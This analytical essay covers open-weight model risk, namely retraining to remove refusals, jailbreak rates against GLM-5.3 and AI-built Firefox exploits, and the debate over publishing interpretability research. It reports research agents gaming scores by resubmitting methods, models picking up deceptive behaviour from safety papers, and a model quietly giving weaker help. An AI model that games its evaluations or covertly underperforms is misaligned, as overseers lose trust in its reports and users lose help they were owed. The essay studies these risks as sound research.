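OpenAI tried to measure the added risk before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually tested how often a model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates reveal little about the risk of open weights, because an attacker can retrain the model. The researchers therefore retrained the model themselves, as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and could spend a million dollars or more on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

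They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as dangerous as possible in two fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that was already available.

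Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but this did little to improve its hacking. No model they tested could attack even the easiest simulated network without hints. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many tries while searching open-source code in private, they add, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on someone's live system. Swire makes the same distinction in his work on secrecy, based on how often an attacker can try.

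OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small and released gpt-oss. The researchers had not given rival open models the same malicious training, so if anything they overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But their training puzzles included no real undiscovered vulnerabilities, and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

They acknowledge a weakness in judging each release only by its added risk. If every new open model is four points better than the last, none of them adds much, but ten releases add 40 points. Something like this has happened with hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could attack OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. By October 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks. The tests were different, but no single release in between seemed to be the one to stop.

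### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove any safeguard, a developer could try to release a model that never learned anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. The strict version of their filter removed every document with at least two terms such as "pathogen", which made up 8.4 per cent of the main training set. A milder version sent some of the suspicious documents to a small AI model, which checked whether each was really about a dangerous topic. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the models trained on filtered text did as well as the others on general knowledge.

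They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. Filtering is something like writing code in a memory-safe language, because it prevents the problem instead of relying on a patch that users may refuse.

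But the attack took only 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. OpenAI's imagined adversary had at least a million dollars. The filtered models also answered questions on dangerous subjects about as well as the unfiltered model when they were given a passage that contained the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. No combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

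How much a developer removes from the training data seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no effect on the model's knowledge of biology.

Filtering training data seems unlikely to work for hacking. A developer can remove most papers about dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant. But a maintainer needs the same knowledge to find and fix a missing size check as an attacker needs to spot it. Much of that knowledge is ordinary programming, and a model without it would be useless for reviewing code.

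### Cheap reviewers that nobody monitors

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The company said 1,097 of them were of medium or high severity and some were about 40 years old. It also opened OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Price is one attraction of open models for a small project. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $0.28 a task for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

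Privacy is another advantage of open models. A maintainer who worries that an embargoed flaw might end up in a company's training data can run an open model on their own machine, and a vendor of closed-source software can use one to search its code without showing it to anyone. Defenders can also use open models when closed ones refuse to help. Anil Madhavapeddy used one to study the flaw in his own library after Claude Fable refused. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

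Attackers can use the same open-weight models to review code, and no company sees what they do with them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but others have had similar experiences with open models. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help them.

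An experiment on Firefox shows what such an attacker could do. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's public code before users get them in a release. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, they gave the model the fixes that were public on release day and up to 48 hours to attack that version. It succeeded every time, at about $1,000 per version, with a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The researchers called the work a security exercise, and none of the companies that ran the model for them stopped it.

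Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000, though an attacker would only have to do that once. The same method failed against Chrome at a similar cost. An attacker would also need people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers overall.

Which side gains more depends on what each could already use. A company that can register with Anthropic or OpenAI already has a better reviewer than GLM-5.3, so the release offers it little beyond a lower price. A criminal whom the safeguards had stopped gets a reviewer they couldn't use before. The low price also helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers have less to check and nothing to fix. The defenders who gain most clearly are volunteers who can't afford a closed model and people whom the closed models refuse, but they also have the least time to write fixes.

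### Did defenders use their head start?

Staged access, such as Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, keeps a skill from everyone else only until somebody releases an open model that has it. Its value therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is based on GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mythos Preview's head start over GLM-5.3 was shorter, at less than five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, after two weeks of testing with selected security companies (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at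 building exploits (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*).

The lag in general ability is shorter still. Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best open model was 93 days behind. If the lag in hacking skills becomes as short, the next head start could be about three months.

Those months help only if defenders can fix flaws in that time. Anthropic's figures from May suggested that open-source projects took between four and 11 months on average to fix the flaws it reported. The table assumes that projects receive every report on the first day and have the same chance of fixing each remaining flaw on every later day.

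| Head start | Flaws fixed in time, if a fix takes 4 months on average | If it takes 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (Z.ai's testing period) | 11% | 4% |
| 3 months (the general lag in December) | 53% | 24% |
| 4 months (AISI's lower figure) | 63% | 30% |
| 6.5 months (Epoch AI's estimate) | 80% | 45% |

A 6.5-month head start is therefore worth having, but it leaves between 20 and 55 per cent of the flaws open. The true share is probably higher, because reports arrive gradually and users still have to install the fixes.

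Defenders used the time to search, and Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws, but repair was slower. The PHP Foundation had its code scanned with Claude Mythos before GLM-5.3 came out, but didn't release the fix for its worst flaws until about eight weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. Even Mozilla, which made better use of early access than almost anyone, was exposed. To break into the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw whose fix had been published with a second flaw that was not public. Mozilla had had Mythos Preview for about six months by then and hadn't fixed the second flaw, though it may have been new. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, after the researchers reported it. In this case outsiders with an open model improved the defence, as Linus's law predicts.

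Some observers think restricting closed models no longer achieves much. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned organisations that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication" of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer expect to keep AI hacking skills from criminals. Other official bodies still see value in the gap between open and closed models. AISI treats it as time to prepare, and says that releasing a model with dangerous skills creates an irreversible risk. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. The White House's voluntary framework for AI companies reportedly doesn't cover open models.

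Evidence of actual harm should eventually settle part of this question. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who defends open models, wrote in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had released the weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without causing much visible damage. The PHP emergency and a run of other serious flaws followed a few weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes software companies face.

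The PHP attacks don't settle the question, because Amazon couldn't tell how the first attackers had learned of the flaws or which AI model they used, if any. Open weights make this harder to find out. A company that runs a closed model may have a record of what an attacker asked it, but if the attacker runs GLM-5.3 on their own machine, investigators have only what they find on the victim's machine.

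## Should findings about how models work inside be published?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's weights do. Auditors and developers can use their findings to check and correct a model, but other people may use them to build more capable models or to weaken safeguards. So far, the benefits of publishing are easier to document than the harms. But AI agents can now read papers and apply the findings, so past experience is a less reliable guide than it was.

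### How a model continues a pattern

In a well-known finding from 2022, researchers at Anthropic explained how parts called induction heads allow a language model to repeat something from earlier in a text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Mrs Okonkwo. When "Mrs" comes up again, the model is likely to predict "Okonkwo", even if the name was rare in its training data.

An attention head is a part of a model that brings information from earlier words to the word the model is working on. In the simplest case, two heads work together to copy a pattern from earlier text. The first attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so in "Mrs Okonkwo", the word "Okonkwo" carries the record "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the second head finds the earlier word with that record, "Okonkwo", and makes it a more likely prediction. This procedure develops during training without anyone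 programming it. Researchers can test the explanation by switching off the heads and seeing whether the model still copies the pattern.

Publication lets other people run such tests, which matters because explanations of this kind are sometimes wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study showed that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. An auditor who had seen only one of the papers would have trusted an explanation that was only partly right. Lan and colleagues add that people who build medical AI or self-driving vehicles make little use of such findings because they can't tell which are valid.

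Auditors also need tools and methods, and publishing them gives outside auditors somewhere to start. The teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing experiment had the model's weights, but weights are of little use to someone who doesn't know how to study them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also offers free programs that test how models behave, such as Petri, which puts a model through staged conversations.

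### Who gains from a published finding?

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders had to study the threat, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University recreated the model to show how easy it was.

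In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept that such arguments often hold for software flaws, but don't think they automatically hold for AI research. They ask how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders could already do. The table applies their main questions to a software flaw and to one of their own examples, AI that imitates voices.

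| Question | A flaw in a program | AI that imitates voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Many could copy a published method, but few could have invented it |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if somebody also publishes an exploit | It depends on whether researchers publish only the idea or also the code and weights |
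| Can defenders act on it? | Usually, with a patch that removes the flaw | Only partly, because people need to recognise one another by voice |
| How quickly does the remedy spread? | At once on a website, and often automatically elsewhere | Slowly, because many people have to change their habits |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. For example, criminals have used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to deceive a company over the telephone. Software might detect such calls, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and the company would have to monitor ordinary conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, which might still justify it.

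The attackers who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same finding. If everyone reasons that way, everything gets published, so they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

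Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast with software now looks too sharp. They wrote that developers can often make patches within weeks and that users receive them easily, but the PHP emergency showed how slow both steps can be. Interpretability also differs from voice imitation because its findings often concern faults in the AI itself. In an appendix, they note that the main remedy for a defective technology is to fix it. The developer of a closed model can do that for every user, but the developer of an open model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

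People who disagree about publishing general findings, such as the discovery of induction heads, disagree about what other researchers will build with them. Induction heads are not a flaw or an attack tool, so there is nothing to patch.

### Safety methods or science?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether openness is desirable depends on what a developer is open about. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He was more worried about openness in basic science and source code, because it narrows the gap between competitors.

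If a leading developer needs six months to make a finished system safe and its nearest rival is a year behind, it can do that work and keep its lead. If everyone has the same algorithms and the rival is one month behind, taking those six months means losing the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable. Bostrom expected that, with enough competitors, at least one would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

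Outsiders may nevertheless improve safety more than performance. Bostrom argued that developers soon notice if their system performs badly but can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe. Outside reviewers can correct that bias, and they may care more about the public good than the company's own staff. This argument applies Linus's law to safety research and is a reason to expect outside review to favour defenders.

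Interpretability falls into both of Bostrom's categories, because a method for understanding a model is both a safety technique and basic science. It is therefore unclear from his advice whether a finding such as induction heads should be published.

### Has publication made models more capable?

Researchers fear that publishing interpretability findings will speed up the development of more capable models, help people weaken safeguards, or teach models how auditors examine them. Most of the debate has been about the first risk. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) describes how a finding could improve a model directly, inspire someone to design a better one, or help developers see sooner whether a change has worked.

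They knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but two papers on new model designs had cited induction heads as a core motivation. Magdalena Wache examined this example in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. Attention heads compare each word in a text with the others, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. A design called H3, published in December 2022, replaces most of the attention with a method whose computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. Its designers used Anthropic's explanation of induction heads to work out how an attention model recalls an earlier item, which their own model also needed to do. A later design, Hyena, built on H3, and its paper credited the same research.

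Wache thought neither design would speed up AI much or become the standard. The case still made her take the risk more seriously, because it showed that understanding models can help people build better ones. Chan replied that people had credited interpretability with advances before, and that as far as he knew, none of those advances had lasted in leading models. He also thought little could be learned from single cases, because most findings have almost no effect and a few have a very large one. Five harmless publications therefore don't show that the sixth will be harmless.

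Whether interpretability research has already made models more capable also depends on what the term covers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes informal studies of how attention behaves, and credits them with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Formal interpretability research may have contributed little.

Both sides use the small size of the safety field as an argument. One of Wache's commenters argued that capabilities researchers will benefit most from any general insight, because there are more of them and their problems are easier. Another replied that when there are already many ways to do something, one more hardly matters. If capabilities researchers have 1,000 workable ideas and safety researchers have ten, a new idea that suits both gives capabilities researchers 0.1 per cent more ideas and safety researchers 10 per cent more. This is a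 good reply if the idea does suit both, but much interpretability research may not yet be good enough to make models safer.

Lucius, a contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, thought findings had been harmless only because they were so shallow. He guessed that researchers would need to understand models well enough to write one by hand that matched GPT-2 before they could detect deception reliably. People with that much insight could probably also build far more powerful systems. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect the benefits and risks to grow together.

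Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy because he wanted a large and thriving field. He would rather researchers chose safer projects than hid the results of dangerous ones. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, another writer compared interpretability tools to cars and guns, which improved through use and thousands of small changes. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, within five years, everyone could easily look inside their models. James Payor disagreed. He liked Anthropic's research on how models work but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, because it is easier to improve a model than to understand it.

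Publishing is easier to justify for routine research tools than for fundamental discoveries. Many people need to use a tool before its faults show, whereas one well-funded company could use a fundamental discovery to build a better model without telling anyone how it works.

### When AI can apply the paper

Until recently, a person had to read a paper, understand it and write the code before its findings could help or harm anyone. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* how much of that work AI agents can now do. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

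For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, writing the code, training the model for about 30 minutes at a time and sharing their results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. A method scored well only if it improved the model on all of the three to five tests, and the researchers rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

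The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and they also worked on a test the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them working for the full 48 hours cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of the computers that trained the models.

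Of the methods the agents tried against sycophancy, 98 per cent built on the same kind of published approach. With the literature survey, the agents closed 29.4 per cent of the gap between the original model's sycophancy score and a perfect score. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the agents closed 20.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly chance, but it is still some of the first direct evidence that publishing safety research helps AI make other AI safer.

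Agents could use published research in the same way to make models more capable. Chen and colleagues expect faster progress on capability than on trustworthiness, because developers can measure gains in capability more easily. Their own agents worked only on faults that existing tests could measure, and they sometimes cheated. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts.

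Publishing a finding helps the would-be misusers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who can apply the finding but could not have discovered it themselves. AI changes how many people can do each. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a certain finding. Without AI, 50 of them could apply the paper and ten of those could have made the discovery themselves, so publication helps 40. If agents can implement papers, perhaps 500 could apply it and 30 could discover it, so publication helps 470. If agents then become so good at research that 400 could make the discovery without the paper, publication helps only 100. Publication would therefore be most dangerous while AI is much better at applying findings than at discovering them.

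Chen and colleagues' results hint that this period may be short for some kinds of research. Chen's team gave the agents one of the human researchers' ideas to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so keeping those particular ideas secret would not have held the agents back much. But the ideas were ways to train away a measurable fault, which is very different from discovering how a model works.

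Instead of restricting research, companies can also restrict the AI that people use to apply it. In June 2026 Anthropic's documents showed that its newest models would give weaker help with developing leading language models, without telling the user. After protests, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Willison, 2026). An interpretability researcher may need the same help as someone building a rival model, so a hidden restriction could spoil safety research without anyone noticing. Such a restriction also has no effect on people who use open models.

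### Safeguards and tests

Chen and colleagues' agents used a published finding about how models refuse harmful requests to make a model refuse more reliably, but the same finding could help someone make a model refuse less. How much harm publication does depends on what attackers could do without the paper. People who have a model's weights can already remove its safeguards cheaply by retraining it, so a paper helps them little. People who use a closed model over the internet can't alter its internals, so the finding is more useful to the model's developer. Publication is riskier if it reveals a weakness that anyone can exploit through an ordinary conversation, in which case the developer needs time to fix it before the paper comes out.

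Safety papers also become training data for later models. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* calls the public record of audits and failures an "adversarial training manual" for the next generation. There is some evidence that models pick up behaviour from such papers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 had absorbed strange behaviour from the company's own published research on deceptive models. Further training largely removed it, and the company now marks such material so that developers can leave it out of training data, according to the passage Willison quotes. This works only if other developers check for the marks.

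*Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses an Anthropic experiment in which models trained on descriptions of a certain kind of cheating became more likely to cheat. Its author still thinks most discussion should stay public. The experiment used far more text than a small group could write about one danger, ordinary safety training cancelled the effect, and descriptions of honest behaviour made models cheat less. The author would keep discussion of a danger private only if the danger is new, hard to think of or especially horrific.

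*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that text about badly behaved AI can make a model less safe, while examples of good behaviour have the opposite effect. In an online reply about the paper, one of its authors argued against removing discussion of AI from training data, because models that knew less about AI would be worse at safety research. By removing it, developers might lose abilities like those of Chen and colleagues' agents.

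Tests are easier to spoil than general knowledge. Hobbhahn and Chan worry that if researchers publish every method for detecting deception, developers will train their models to pass those tests and miss other kinds of deception. They recommend keeping some tests in reserve. *Intentional design* describes the company Goodfire's plan to use interpretability to guide training. Critics in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* fear that a measure becomes less reliable once developers train models against it, though one of them was unsure whether this applies to Goodfire's approach. Secrecy doesn't remove this danger, because a developer can also train models against its own private test.

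### Publish, delay or share with a few?

| | More capable models | Weaker safeguards | Models that know the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish in full at once** | Every developer can use the finding | Attackers may act before developers do | The details can enter the next model's training data |
| **Publish after a delay** | Competitors have to wait, unless they make the discovery themselves | Developers can correct closed models first, but not copies of open ones | Later models may still learn the details |
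| **Share with selected auditors** | Only the chosen group can use it, if its members keep their word | Developers can act while most attackers don't know | Auditors can keep tests in reserve |

Delaying publication is most useful when a finding reveals a flaw that someone needs to fix. It gives the developer of a closed model time to retrain it. Like an embargo on a software flaw, the delay fails if someone else makes the same discovery. When the finding is a general insight into how models work, a delay mainly protects the discoverer's lead over competitors.

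Google DeepMind appears to delay papers for that commercial reason. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of a Financial Times report, the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One of its researchers couldn't imagine the company publishing the papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers block some papers altogether. In Bostrom's terms, this policy may make the race less close, but it also deprives outsiders of research they could check. Neither article suggests that the company weighs the effect on safety.

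Nate Soares, who contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, would prefer a large community whose members share findings freely with each other, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them to make AI more capable. Payor suggested a website where authors choose their readers, perhaps with legal agreements. Goodfire already does something similar, saying in *Our approach to safety* that it removed features linked to harmful content from its public tool and lets safety researchers request access to them.

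Deciding how many auditors to include is difficult. Suppose each auditor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a mistake in a finding, and a 1 per cent chance each month of leaking the finding. With five auditors, there is a 41 per cent chance that somebody notices the mistake and a 74 per cent chance that the finding is still secret after six months. With 20 auditors, the first figure rises to 88 per cent and the second falls to 30 per cent. PHP's developers had the same problem when they shared their fix with many companies and it leaked early.

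Small circles also tend to leave out newcomers and people without connections, who may be the most likely to question what insiders believe. Hobbhahn and Chan would therefore restrict only research that could greatly advance capabilities, and publish the rest widely. They consider it very low-risk to publish another example of a known mechanism and fairly safe to publish detection methods, though their own worry about spoiled tests is a reason to hold back some of these methods. They are most cautious about fundamental insights. An undetected mistake in a fundamental insight would also mislead the most people, so researchers have the strongest reason to pay for thorough outside checks of these findings before deciding whether to publish.
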